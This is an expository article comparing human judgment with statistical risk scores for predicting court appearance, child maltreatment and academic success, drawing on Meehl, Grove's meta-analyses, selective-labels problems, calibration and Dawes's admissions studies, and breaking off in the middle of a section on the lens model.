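# Human and statistical prediction of individual outcomes: school success, child maltreatment and court appearance

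## What is compared, and how accuracy is measured

Courts, colleges and child-protection agencies act on forecasts about individuals, such as whether a defendant will come back for trial, whether a student will finish a degree, or whether a child is safe at home. A judge, an admissions officer or a social worker can make such a forecast from experience. It can also come from a formula fitted to past cases, usually as a risk score, a number that ranks people by the estimated probability of an outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) gives the examples of colleges weighing an applicant's risk of not completing the course and judges weighing the risk of a new offence when they decide whether to hold someone before trial.

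In most of these settings a person makes the final decision and may overrule the score. This makes sense only if that person can tell, at least sometimes, that the score is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied child-abuse hotline workers who had seen miscalculated risk scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they wrote that people may be expected to notice when an image classifier has tagged a dog as a cat, but are less reliable at assessing which students will succeed, which children are at risk or which defendants will appear in court. This remark is a single sentence near the end of the paper, whose own findings about human overrides were fairly encouraging. It contains two empirical claims, one about seeing and one about forecasting, and either could be false or true only in some cases. Testing them requires carefully defining what counts as a human forecast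 and what counts as an error.

### Who combines the information

In human judgment, which psychologists call clinical prediction, a person makes a forecast by combining information mentally. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule or fitted model combines the information, so the same inputs always give the same output. The psychologists Grove and Meehl drew a similar distinction between using an equation, graph or actuarial table and relying on a human judge's informal conclusion.

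Whether a prediction is human or statistical depends on how the data are combined. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, notes that Paul Meehl, who set the terms of this debate in 1954, carefully distinguished the kind of data from the way of combining them. A formula can use interviews and life histories as well as test scores. If a social worker rates a parent's hostility from one to five and enters the rating into a formula, the prediction is still statistical, although it draws on human perception. A judge who reads a printed criminal record and decides by intuition is using human judgment on data that a computer could have used.

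Meehl's comparison also required that the question have a small set of possible answers and that the person and the formula receive the same information. The second condition often fails outside the laboratory. A judge sees how the defendant behaves in the courtroom, and a hotline worker hears the caller's voice. Facts that the human decision-maker has and the model lacks are called private information, and they may make a forecast better or worse. Comparing a judge who has private information with a model that lacks it therefore measures both access to facts and skill at combining them, and separating the two takes extra work.

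### Truths that exist already and truths that do not

De-Arteaga and colleagues divide the tasks that people share with machines into diagnostic and prognostic ones. In a diagnostic task, such as finding a fault in a cockpit or a disease in a patient, the truth already exists and somebody could in principle know it. In a prognostic task, such as predicting whether a defendant will appear at a hearing weeks away, the outcome has not happened yet. His appearance may depend on a shift change or a missed bus that nobody can foresee from his file, so some uncertainty is irreducible and every forecaster will make mistakes.

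The distinction makes little difference when fitting a model. Hardt and Recht (2021) observe in their machine learning textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, that unknown outcomes, "be they future or unobserved", often follow patterns in past observations, and the same techniques work for both. The distinction matters a great deal to a person who must check the output, because she can compare the label "cat" with the picture but has nothing at hand to compare with a 30% risk of non-appearance.

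The three human examples are not all purely prognostic. Whether a child is at risk depends partly on whether someone is hurting the child now, which a visitor to the home might establish, but the hotline worker has only a telephone call to go on. Similarly, a shadow on a scan may have a definite cause that no reader can determine from the image. Tasks therefore differ both in whether the truth exists yet and in whether the overseer can find it out.

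### Four numbers

The base rate is the share of cases in which the outcome occurs. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, used 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania, in which about 3.8% of defendants failed to appear (missed a required court date). A rule that predicts "will appear" for everybody is right in 96.2% of these cases but identifies none of the people who will miss court. Percentage correct is therefore a poor measure of accuracy for rare outcomes. When an outcome is rare, even an informative score can produce more false positives than correct flags. Suppose a score flags 70% of the people who will miss court and only 20% of those who will appear. Among 1,000 defendants at this base rate, it flags about 27 of the 38 who will miss court and about 192 of the 962 who will appear, so roughly seven in eight flags are wrong.

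Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. If a tutor predicts that four students will finish in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and they actually finish 2, 1, 4, 3, the correlation is 0.6. Its square, 0.36, is the share of the variation in the results that a straight line through the predictions accounts for, so a fairly high correlation can still leave most of the variation unexplained. Correlation can also be used for yes-or-no outcomes, and Steging and Zbiegień report a version of it for three types of model. For the defendants whose behaviour was observable, it was about 0.1, which is weak.

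For risk scores, researchers more often report the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If five defendants have scores of 9, 7, 5, 4 and 2, and those with 9 and 4 miss court, there are six ways to pair a defendant who missed court with one who appeared. The defendant with 9 outranks all three who appeared, and the one with 4 outranks only the one with 2, so the AUC is four sixths, or 0.67. Dividing every score by ten would not change the AUC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

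A forecaster is well calibrated if, among all the people given a 20% risk, about 20 in every 100 go on to have the outcome. A forecaster who gives everybody the base rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank people by risk, so the AUC is 0.5. A model can also rank people well while its probabilities are too high or too low. Steging and Zbiegień trained their models on sets in which half of the defendants had missed court, a common technique when an outcome is rare. This need not harm the ranking, but it will generally push the raw probabilities far above 3.8% unless someone rescales them.

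Recht uses the Brier score to derive a reason to aim for calibration. The score is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If a share *q* of people with identical recorded facts have the outcome, and all of them receive the same forecast *p*, their average score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the best forecast from the recorded facts is the group's own rate. For example, if two of ten people with identical files miss their court dates, a forecast of 20% for each person gives an average score of 0.16, compared with 0.17 for a forecast of 10%, 0.20 for 0% and 0.25 for 50%.

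Some psychologists disliked this step from the group to the person. Recht reproduces Gordon Allport's 1942 complaint that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that *this* delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, since he is certain either to reoffend or not to. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered a similar complaint in medicine by asking how doctors themselves could learn from earlier patients if every patient is unique. Hill's answer seems right as far as it goes, but part of Allport's point still holds and matters for oversight, because one outcome cannot refute a forecast of 80% or 20%. A single picture of a dog labelled "cat" is enough to show an error, but a defendant with a 20% risk who misses court may be one of the two in ten expected to do so even if the score is accurate.

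### One hundred defendants

All four measures require knowing how each case turned out, but the decision under study often makes this impossible. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes data as selectively labelled when human decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. For example, when a judge jails a defendant, nobody can observe whether that defendant would have missed court if released.

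Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, keeps 30 in jail and releases 70, of whom 10 miss court. If each release counts as a forecast that the defendant will appear, and each detention as a forecast that he would not have, the judge was correct for 60 of the 70 released defendants. The judge's overall accuracy also depends on whether the 30 detained defendants would have appeared if released, which nobody observed.

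| Assumption about the 30 in jail | Would have missed court | Base rate among all 100 | Judge right in |
|---|---|---|---|
| All would have appeared | 0 | 10% | 60 cases |
| Same rate as the released | about 4 | about 14% | about 64 cases |
| Half would have appeared | 15 | 25% | 75 cases |
| None would have appeared | 30 | 40% | 90 cases |

The judge's apparent accuracy ranges from 60% to 90%, depending on how many of the people in jail we assume would have missed court. The recorded facts are the same in every case. Releasing everybody would have been right in 90 cases under the first assumption and in 60 under the last. The judge does better than that simple policy only if more than half of the people in jail would have missed court.

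Anyone who trains a model on such records has to pick a row, knowingly or not. Steging and Zbiegień tried five methods on the Pennsylvania cases. One keeps the recorded outcomes, which amounts to picking the first row, since people in jail almost always come to court. The 3.8% base rate is therefore also suspect, because it counts detained defendants among those who appeared. Another method treats every detention as a failure to appear, which assumes that judges detained only people who would have missed court. A third drops the detained defendants altogether, which assumes that judges chose them at random. The fourth gives extra weight to released defendants who resemble the detained, and the fifth assigns detained defendants the outcomes of the most similar released defendants. None of the methods' assumptions can be verified from the data, and the choice of method sometimes changed the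 predictions more than the choice of model did.

The same gap affects a comparison between the judge and a model when the model would release someone whom the judge jailed. If the model would jail someone whom the judge released, the outcome is on record. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, had this problem with small-scale lending. He had repayment data on borrowers whom loan officers had approved and a model would have refused, but not on applicants whom the officers had refused and the model would have approved. He describes how to bound the answer by assuming first that all of the unseen cases go badly and then that none do. Suppose a model agrees with our judge on everyone except 15 of the 30 people in jail, whom it would release. The model could be right in anywhere from 15 fewer cases than the judge to 15 more.

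Further assumptions can narrow such a range, and Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, did so by using the near-random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. Looking for similar people who were released does not always work. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that an offender may be ineligible for bail under certain conditions, so that no comparable person was ever released. The same problem arises outside the courts. A college has no grades for the applicants it rejected, and a hotline call that nobody investigates cannot lead to a child's removal from home.

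### Decisions are not forecasts

The table marks the judge's decisions as if they were forecasts, which is also somewhat unfair to the judge, because a decision combines a forecast with a view of how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a judge regards a missed court date as three times as bad as a needless detention. At a risk of 25% the expected harms are equal (0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1), and above that the judge should detain. A colleague who weighs the two harms the other way round should detain only above 75%. The two could agree on every probability and still disagree about everyone whose risk falls between 25% and 75%. When the stricter judge detains someone at 30% risk, that judge believes the person would probably have appeared. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a form of evaluation that gives one weight to outcomes such as a missed hearing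 and a separate weight to the detention itself.

Decision-makers may also have aims that have nothing to do with the predicted outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because the law allows few such aims; in New York, a judge at a bail hearing should consider only the risk of flight. Sentencing also involves deterrence, retribution and remorse, so a model's better forecasts of reoffending do not show that a judge sentences badly. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) adds that some morally relevant facts may not be available for training a model, which is a reason to want a judge who can consider them.

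Hotline workers have similar discretion. De-Arteaga and colleagues list the agency's resources, recent investigations of the family and the content of the call among the factors that properly affect the decision to investigate. A worker who overrides a high score may accept it as a fair estimate of risk and still think an investigation would be pointless that week, so an override is weak evidence that the worker thought the score was wrong.

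A model's target variable, the recorded event it is trained to predict, may only stand in for what matters. The Allegheny County child maltreatment tool has two target variables: a child's removal from home and a further call to the hotline. Neither is the same as maltreatment, because removal depends partly on what officials decide and a further call depends on someone making it. With students, even defining what matters is hard. *Artificial or intelligent?*, a paper on selection for medical school, notes that there is no consensus on what a good doctor is, which researchers call the criterion problem, while exam results are much easier to record.

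Even failure to appear, which seems a clear-cut outcome, can be recorded differently for different defendants. In Dallas County, Texas, according to *The link between bond forfeiture and pretrial release mechanism*, a missed hearing leads to a court judgment against the bond if the defendant was released on a cash, attorney or commercial bond. A missed hearing does not automatically lead to that judgment for defendants released through the county's pretrial services, so the researchers used a different entry, a bond "held insufficient", as the best available sign. Some of any difference in failure rates between the two groups could therefore come from how missed hearings are recorded.

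Most of the evidence that formulas predict better than experts comes from psychology, and much of it predates these concerns. Kleinberg and colleagues call that early work visionary, but say its robustness is hard to judge because it largely ignored selective labels and, to a lesser degree, the decision-maker's other aims.

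## Seventy years of comparisons between experts and formulas

Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) set off most of this research. Meehl asked whether a clinician (his word for any human specialist) or a formula forecasts better. He had come to psychology through the followers of Freud, who explain a person's troubles from that person's own history, and had then studied under behaviourists who wanted general laws and statistics. Recht describes the book as an inquiry into where each approach belongs.

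Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinician or more accurate. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reproduces the passage, in which Meehl also declines to draw a general law from so few cases. Nearly all the studies concerned success in training or school, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis. They contained little about how skilled the clinicians were, and only five scored each clinician separately. Some formulas had an unfair advantage because researchers had fitted them to the same people whose outcomes they then "predicted", while others were handicapped by guessed weights. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, attributed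 the one result in the clinicians' favour to inflated test statistics and rescored it as a tie.

The earliest comparison dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about men on parole from Illinois prisons, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, and counted how many were in each man's favour. Of 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts, one offended again; of 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Prison psychiatrists had also made forecasts. According to Meehl, two of them were right for 85% and 80% of the men they expected to succeed, and Burgess's count was right for 76%. For predicted failures, the psychiatrists were right in 30% and 51% of cases and the count in 69%. Recht puts the count's accuracy at 86% for predicted successes and 51% for predicted failures. A stricter cut-off could explain the difference, because requiring more favourable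 facts makes predictions of success more reliable and predictions of failure less so. On either set of figures, the count compared well with the psychiatrists, even though it classified every man and they could leave out doubtful cases.

Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia had a more lopsided result. Wittman built a scale from 30 ratings of each patient's history and psychiatric examination, with weights chosen by judgment. The scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients and the psychiatric staff for about 45%, as calculated from the hit rates that Grove and Meehl list for each degree of recovery. The staff also assessed how the patients turned out, which probably made their forecasts look more accurate than they were. Some of the 30 ratings were highly interpretive, such as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. The staff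 formed such impressions every day, so the scale's advantage probably came from how it added them up.

### Two meta-analyses

Meehl's book provoked many more comparisons, which two groups later pooled. William Grove looked for studies, published in English since the 1920s, that reported at least one human forecast and one mechanical forecast about health or human behaviour. "Mechanical" covered any method with exactly reproducible results, from a single cut-off on a test to a fitted equation. He found 136 studies containing 617 comparisons. The forecasters included psychologists, doctors, social workers, parole boards and admissions committees, and they predicted things such as diagnoses, job success, violence and business bankruptcy.

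Grove left out studies in which the person and the formula had judged different people, since one of them might have had easier cases. He also required that the formula use no information the person lacked, and in most of the studies the person had more. For each study he took the median difference in accuracy, and he called the result decisive only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. Grove and Meehl report that 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the person. The eight had nothing obvious in common. The forecasters' experience and years of training made little difference.

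In their full report, published in 2000, Grove and four colleagues put the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10%. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6–16%. The count of 64 against 8 corresponds to 47% and 6%, the figures most favourable to formulas. Even with the least favourable figures, 33% and 16%, formulas did substantially better about twice as often as they did substantially worse.

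Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, covered only predictions by mental health practitioners. They drew 92 effect sizes (standardised measures of the difference between two results) from 67 studies across 56 years of research. Formulas were somewhat more accurate overall. In the most stringent sample, with 48 effect sizes, their accuracy was 13% higher. Recht classifies 52% of those 48 as favouring formulas, 38% as comparable and 10% as favouring clinicians. The size of the advantage varied with the type of prediction, the setting, the formula and the amount of information available. Both groups searched many of the same decades of psychology, so they probably counted many of the same studies, and the second result is only partly independent of the first.

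A large share of these comparisons are near-ties. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to score a tie for the formula, because a formula usually costs less. That makes sense for an agency that must choose one or the other, but for oversight it also matters whether the expert and the formula make the same mistakes, which total accuracy doesn't show. Suppose each is wrong in 30 of 100 cases. If they are wrong about the same 30 people, the expert can't correct any of the formula's mistakes. If they are wrong about different people, 60 in all, an expert who could tell when the formula was wrong would be very useful.

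### Why formulas tend to win

One advantage of a formula is consistency. A person who reads the same file on Monday and on Friday may reach different conclusions, and this variation can only make their forecasts less accurate. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe research that splits human forecasts into three parts: random variation, a part that a weighted sum of the recorded facts could reproduce, and a stable remainder that might reflect intuition or a feel for patterns. Only the weighted-sum part was related to the actual outcomes. This helps explain why a formula fitted to a forecaster's own past ratings can forecast better than the forecaster.

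Better weights also help, but less than one might expect. If several facts point towards the same outcome, changing their weights has little effect on the weighted sum, as long as each fact counts in the right direction. Burgess could therefore do well by giving all 21 facts equal weight. However, Grove and Meehl found that fitted weights produced the best results on average and that unweighted sums did less well.

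People seem to have more trouble combining observations than making them. In one study that Meehl describes, skilled readers of social-work interviews rated several fairly complex factors in each case. A crude index of their ratings correlated 0.52 with the clients' later progress in a new sample of 47 cases. When the same readers predicted progress directly, their predictions had no validity and they disagreed with one another. In a similar example from Dawes and colleagues, pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, on nine features and also rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine ratings had a modest one.

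A fitted formula also gives little or no weight to facts that had no relation to the outcome in past cases, while a person may find them hard to ignore. Parole interviewers in Pennsylvania in 1977 and 1978 met each prisoner, had reports from the prison staff, and rated the risk of future crime. The parole board made final decisions in 743 cases. It granted parole in 84.7% of them and departed from the interviewer's recommendation once. About a quarter of those released failed within a year. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted any of the outcomes, and the highest correlation was 0.06. A model that used three facts (type of offence, number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules) had a correlation of 0.22.

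That is still a poor forecast, since a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Dawes and colleagues point out that a parolee's future may depend on which old friends he meets in his first days out of jail. Selective labels are a problem here too, since the interviewers may have been good at deciding whom to keep in prison. Dawes and colleagues dismiss such explanations as speculation without data. That is a little unfair, because the dispute is about the missing data. But the board refused parole to only about 114 of the 743, and the interviewers' ratings should still have had some value among the other 629.

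### Recht's argument from averages

Recht offers a more general explanation. He extends the Brier-score calculation to any way of scoring forecasts and argues that formulas outperform experts almost by definition once people agree on which one to use.

1. Choose a score *S*(*p*, *y*) for making forecast *p* when the outcome turns out to be *y* (again 1 or 0), such as the Brier score or a simple count of mistakes. Judge each forecaster by the average score over all cases.
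2. Sort the people into groups with identical recorded facts *x*. A forecaster who has only those facts, and treats like cases alike, must give everyone in a group the same forecast.
3. If the event happens in a share *q* of the group, the group's average score is *q* *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) *S*(*p*, 0).
4. Nothing about any single member appears in this expression, so the best forecast depends only on *q* and on the chosen score.
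5. Nobody knows *q* for future cases, but if the future resembles the past, the rate among earlier people with the same facts is a reasonable estimate.

Suppose that 100 defendants have identical files and 20 of them will miss court. The rule that gets the most yes-or-no forecasts right is to predict that everyone will appear, which is correct 80 times. A judge who knows that about a fifth will miss court might instead pick 20 people by instinct. If that instinct is no better than chance, about 4 of those 20 will miss court and about 64 of the other 80 will appear, so the judge is right about 68 times. The judge does worse than the rule because each person picked is still more likely to appear than to miss court.

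Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure fixes the best method in advance. The argument is sound, but it describes an ideal formula that has the correct rate for every group. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a million ways, far more than the 90,732 Pennsylvania cases that Steging and Zbiegień used, so most of the groups would be empty. A real formula has to estimate their rates from roughly similar people, and those estimates may be poor. Recht also warns that a model can use too few facts or too many, and that missing data are a persistent problem in predictions about people. The mathematics therefore limits how well anyone can predict from the recorded facts, but only studies can show whether a particular formula comes closer to that limit than a particular expert.

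The argument also depends on two conditions that may not hold. First, the question must have a short list of possible answers. "Will this defendant miss court?" has two, but "What would help this family?" has no list on which to count successes, and Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open questions like this. Second, the facts must be in a form that a machine can process. If nobody records what the clinician sees, it remains private information, and step 2 no longer limits the clinician to the group's rate. Machines can process much more now than in 1986, when Meehl remarked that they could barely recognise printed characters. Recht notes that language models can now process detailed health records.

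Recht gives most weight to the condition that everyone accepts evaluation on average. The person affected by a decision cares more about that case than about the average, and doctors and trial judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out. If a court counts only missed hearings, releasing a father so that his children have someone at home can only hurt the judge's score. Recht concludes that people should be careful about which kinds of discretion they take away.

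A formula also predicts well only if the future resembles the past, and populations often change faster than anyone updates the formula. According to Recht, medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. Past experience misleads experts too if the new cases are completely different. Dawes and colleagues respond to the charge that formulas are rigid by arguing that researchers can refit them as results come in, but this answers the charge only where somebody does so. They add that clinicians, by comparison, seldom find out what became of their patients.

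### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known objection to formulas. In his example, an actuarial table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero, while the table still gives 90% because it has no entry for broken legs.

Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice such things. He answered that hunches have a success rate too, and that one can count how often a clinician is right after calling a case different. He wrote that "we would be well advised to ignore" a clinician whose record is worse than the table's.

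A judge can have useful information and still fail this test. Suppose a judge notices something about 20 of the same 100 defendants and predicts that those 20 will miss court. Each correct override raises the judge's score by one relative to the formula's, and each mistaken one lowers it by one, so the judge does better than the formula only if more than half of the 20 miss court. If 14 do, the judge is right 88 times, against 80 for the formula. If 8 do, the judge is right only 76 times, even though 8 in 20 is twice the base rate.

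The judge treated a weak hint as if it were as decisive as a broken leg. If the judge had raised the estimated risk for those 20 people from 20% to 40% and left the other estimates unchanged, the average Brier score would have improved from 0.160 to 0.152. A little extra knowledge can improve a probability estimate without justifying a different decision.

Experts had extra facts in most of Grove's 136 studies, and those studies allow a rough test of the objection. If decisive facts were common and experts recognised them reliably, experts should have beaten the formulas often, but they did so only eight times. In one study of student grades, counsellors who had interviewed each student and read an eight-page form predicted no better than a clerk who put two numbers into an equation.

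Researchers have also given people the formula's answer and let them try to improve on it. In one experiment that Dawes and colleagues describe, people picked which of two baseball players had won an annual award. They were told that the player from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Following the rule of always picking that player would have given 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both averaged fewer than 14. The knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often. Similarly, when experts were given a simple rule for telling psychosis from neurosis in personality-test profiles, their judgments were less valid than the rule's results. Dawes and colleagues admit that researchers have run such tests in only a few settings.

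The exceptions that Dawes and colleagues cite come mostly from medicine. In a 1989 study of intensive care, a specialist who had examined the patients and taken their histories predicted outcomes better than APACHE-II, a scoring system based on physiological measurements and chronic illness. In another 1989 study, doctors who saw the patients made better diagnoses than a formula based on Bayes' theorem. Dawes and colleagues suspect that the doctors did better because they had facts that the formulas lacked, and that adding those facts to the formulas might have reversed the result. A later version of the scoring system, APACHE-III, did predict survival better than clinical judgment. But if a missing fact is rare, researchers may never have enough cases to estimate its weight, and until someone adds it to the formula, only the clinician can use it.

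These studies could also miss the value of rare, decisive facts. Interviews and personality questionnaires mostly yield weak hints, whereas a broken leg nearly settles the matter. If one case in 100 contains a decisive fact, an expert who catches every one and otherwise follows the formula gains at most one percentage point of accuracy, which Grove would have counted as a tie. The studies are therefore good grounds for doubting experts who often override a formula on general impressions, but much weaker evidence about experts who override it rarely and on a plain fact. A judge's private information about a defendant could be either a general impression or a plain fact.

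### Doctors and diagnostic rules

The strongest evidence on the experts' side also comes from medicine. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment*, looked at rules that help doctors diagnose patients. The Ottawa ankle rules, for instance, help doctors decide whether an injured ankle needs an X-ray. The review included only studies in which the rule and the doctor assessed the same patients at about the same point in their care, and only rules that researchers had tested on patients other than those used to develop them.

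The review covers 31 studies of 13 conditions, found in searches that ended in March 2013. Sanders and colleagues measured how many patients each method cleared of disease and how many of those patients were ill. In 41 comparisons, the doctors did not have the rule's result. The table sorts these comparisons by both measures. One side is ahead if it did better on one measure and no worse on the other. The figure of 10 was calculated by subtraction from the published counts.

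| Illnesses missed by the rule | Patients cleared by the rule | Comparisons | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than doctors | Fewer | 2 | Neither (trade-off) |
| About the same | More | 7 | Rule |
| About the same | About the same | 16 | Neither (tie) |
| About the same | Fewer | 10 | Doctors |
| More than doctors | More | 2 | Neither (trade-off) |
| More than doctors | About the same | 3 | Doctors |
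| More than doctors | Fewer | 1 | Doctors |

Doctors were ahead in 14 comparisons and rules in 7. No rule both missed fewer illnesses and cleared more patients than the doctors did. These results are very different from Grove's 64 to 8 in favor of formulas, although "about the same" here means that a statistical test found no clear difference, which often happens in small studies even when one method is better.

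Part of the contrast comes from what the researchers measured. Sanders and colleagues attribute the trade-offs mainly to different thresholds. To miss few cases, the makers of a rule may set it to send anyone with a slight chance of illness for tests, which raises many false alarms. Each doctor, by contrast, has his or her own unstated threshold. Two methods can therefore rank patients by risk equally well and still differ on both columns of the table. The threshold also depends on the question, because a doctor needs more evidence to declare an ankle broken than to order an X-ray.

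Sanders and colleagues also judged 27 of the 31 studies to be at high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Some flaws favoured the rules, as when researchers applied a rule to old records and may already have known the diagnosis. Other flaws favoured the doctors, who in studies of ankles and sore throats probably knew that every patient would get an X-ray or a throat swab anyway, and so could clear people more freely than in ordinary practice. In two of the three ankle and foot studies, doctors cleared more patients than the Ottawa rules did. But in a randomised trial in France, using the rules led to X-rays for 79% of patients, compared with 99.6% when emergency doctors decided for themselves.

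Even with these reservations, the review is a good reason not to apply the results from parole and psychotherapy to every expert. The doctors were judging whether a patient was already ill, and they could examine the leg or listen to the chest. They also tend to learn from a scan or a swab within days whether they were right, which parole interviewers rarely do. Both probably help, though the review did not test either separately.

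Five further comparisons tested a rule against doctors who saw its result and could overrule it. In two of these, the rule alone missed more illnesses than the doctors did with its help. In two others, it missed about as many and cleared more patients, so the doctors' changes only added false alarms. Randomised trials are a better test of what a rule adds to a doctor's judgment. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) found 27 such trials, covering 14 conditions. In most, the main outcome was a decision about treatment or testing, and most had a high or uncertain risk of bias in at least three of six respects.

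## Predicting grades and degree completion

In 1943 Theodore Sarbin published an early comparison of experts and formulas, in which counsellors predicted college grades no better than a clerk with an equation. According to Grove and Meehl, the equation was a weighted sum of a student's college aptitude test score and high-school record, and Sarbin tested it on freshmen whose grades had not been used to set the weights. The counsellors' interviews and forms may have held nothing useful, or the counsellors may have combined them badly with what they already knew. Later experiments examined these two explanations separately.

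### An admissions committee in Oregon

Robyn Dawes studied how the University of Oregon's psychology department chose its graduate students. He reported the results in *A case study of graduate admissions* (1971) and discussed them again in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In the spring of 1969, professors rated 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967 on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes then checked how well forecasts based on the students' application files agreed with these ratings.

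The admissions committee's average rating of each applicant had a correlation of 0.19 with the professors' later ratings. Dawes fitted a regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce past outcomes. It used the applicant's score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE, a standard American admission test), undergraduate grade average, and the selectivity of the applicant's college. For students whose ratings had not been used to set the weights, its correlation was 0.38. When Dawes put the three numbers on a common scale and weighted them equally, the correlation was 0.48. According to the 1971 paper, two of the conventional measures, each used alone, also predicted the professors' ratings better than the committee did.

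The committee's correlation of 0.19 is imprecise, though. The committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate it. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes both formulas' results. The Oregon study alone would not prove much, but other studies found similar results.

A dean who heard the results was unimpressed by the formula too, and wrote that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that accounting for 16% of the variation (a correlation of 0.4) is better than 4% (0.2). He was more struck by the dean's assumption that somebody could predict the other 84%. The applicants were bright people of about 20, and their careers would depend partly on things that had not happened yet, such as joining a research group that later disbanded.

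### The students without grades

The committee may also have looked worse at predicting success than it was because the professors rated only admitted students, which is another case of the selective labels problem. Admitted students resemble one another on whatever the college used to choose them, so those measures vary less and tend to correlate more weakly with later success, an effect called range restriction.

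Suppose a college selects on one test. Let *r* be the correlation between the test and later grades among all applicants, and let *u* be the spread of scores among admitted students divided by the spread among all applicants. If grades rise with scores in a straight line and with even scatter, the correlation among admitted students is *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²). With *r* = 0.50 and *u* = 0.5, it is 0.28. A given difference in scores still predicts the same difference in grades, but a researcher who looked only at enrolled students would think the test much weaker than it is among all applicants.

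Studying only admitted students can make a comparison unfair to the committee, as well as understating how well both methods predict. A committee selects on its own ratings, so their range shrinks more than the range of test scores or grades. If the Oregon committee's ratings varied half as much among admitted students as among all applicants, its correlation of 0.19 would correspond to about 0.36 in the full pool. The formulas' correlations would rise too, by an amount that depends on how closely the three measures tracked the committee's ratings. Dawes adds that a committee tends to accept a weak test score only when the grades are strong, so among admitted students high scores tend to go with low grades, which makes each measure look less predictive on its own than it is.

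Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, recount that in 1979 the legislature forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to take 50 more applicants late in the season. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of impressions from interviews in which each interviewer asked whatever he or she liked. By the end of medical training and one further year, there were no meaningful differences between them and the students accepted initially in dropout, academic or clinical performance, or honours. The 50 may have been near misses, so the episode does not show that any applicant would have done as well. It does suggest that the interviews added little to the prediction of success among borderline applicants, where a committee most needs help.

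### Replacing judges with models of themselves

A study at the University of Illinois avoided the unfairness in the Oregon comparison, because its judges had no part in admitting the students. Eighty psychology graduate students predicted the first-year grade averages of 90 first-year students in their department from ten facts about each, including test scores, college grades and peer ratings. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades.

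The researchers also tried judgmental bootstrapping, which fits a regression model to predict a judge's ratings of many applicants from the recorded facts, then uses the fitted weights in place of the judge. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for something unrelated.) The model uses no data on how the students turned out, yet every Illinois judge's model predicted grades better than the judge did.

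The correlations below come from Dawes's 1979 paper. In the second row, 41 graduate students at Oregon predicted the same Illinois grades.

| Forecasts of | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
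| Oregon faculty ratings, by the committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

An equation known as the lens model shows where a judge loses accuracy. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, write the correlation between a judge's forecasts and the outcomes as

*r* = *G* · *R*ₛ · *R*ₑ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₛ²) · √(1 − *R*ₑ²)

- *R*ₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the facts predicts the outcome.
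- *R*ₛ is how closely the judge's forecasts follow any weighted sum at all, which makes it a measure of consistency.
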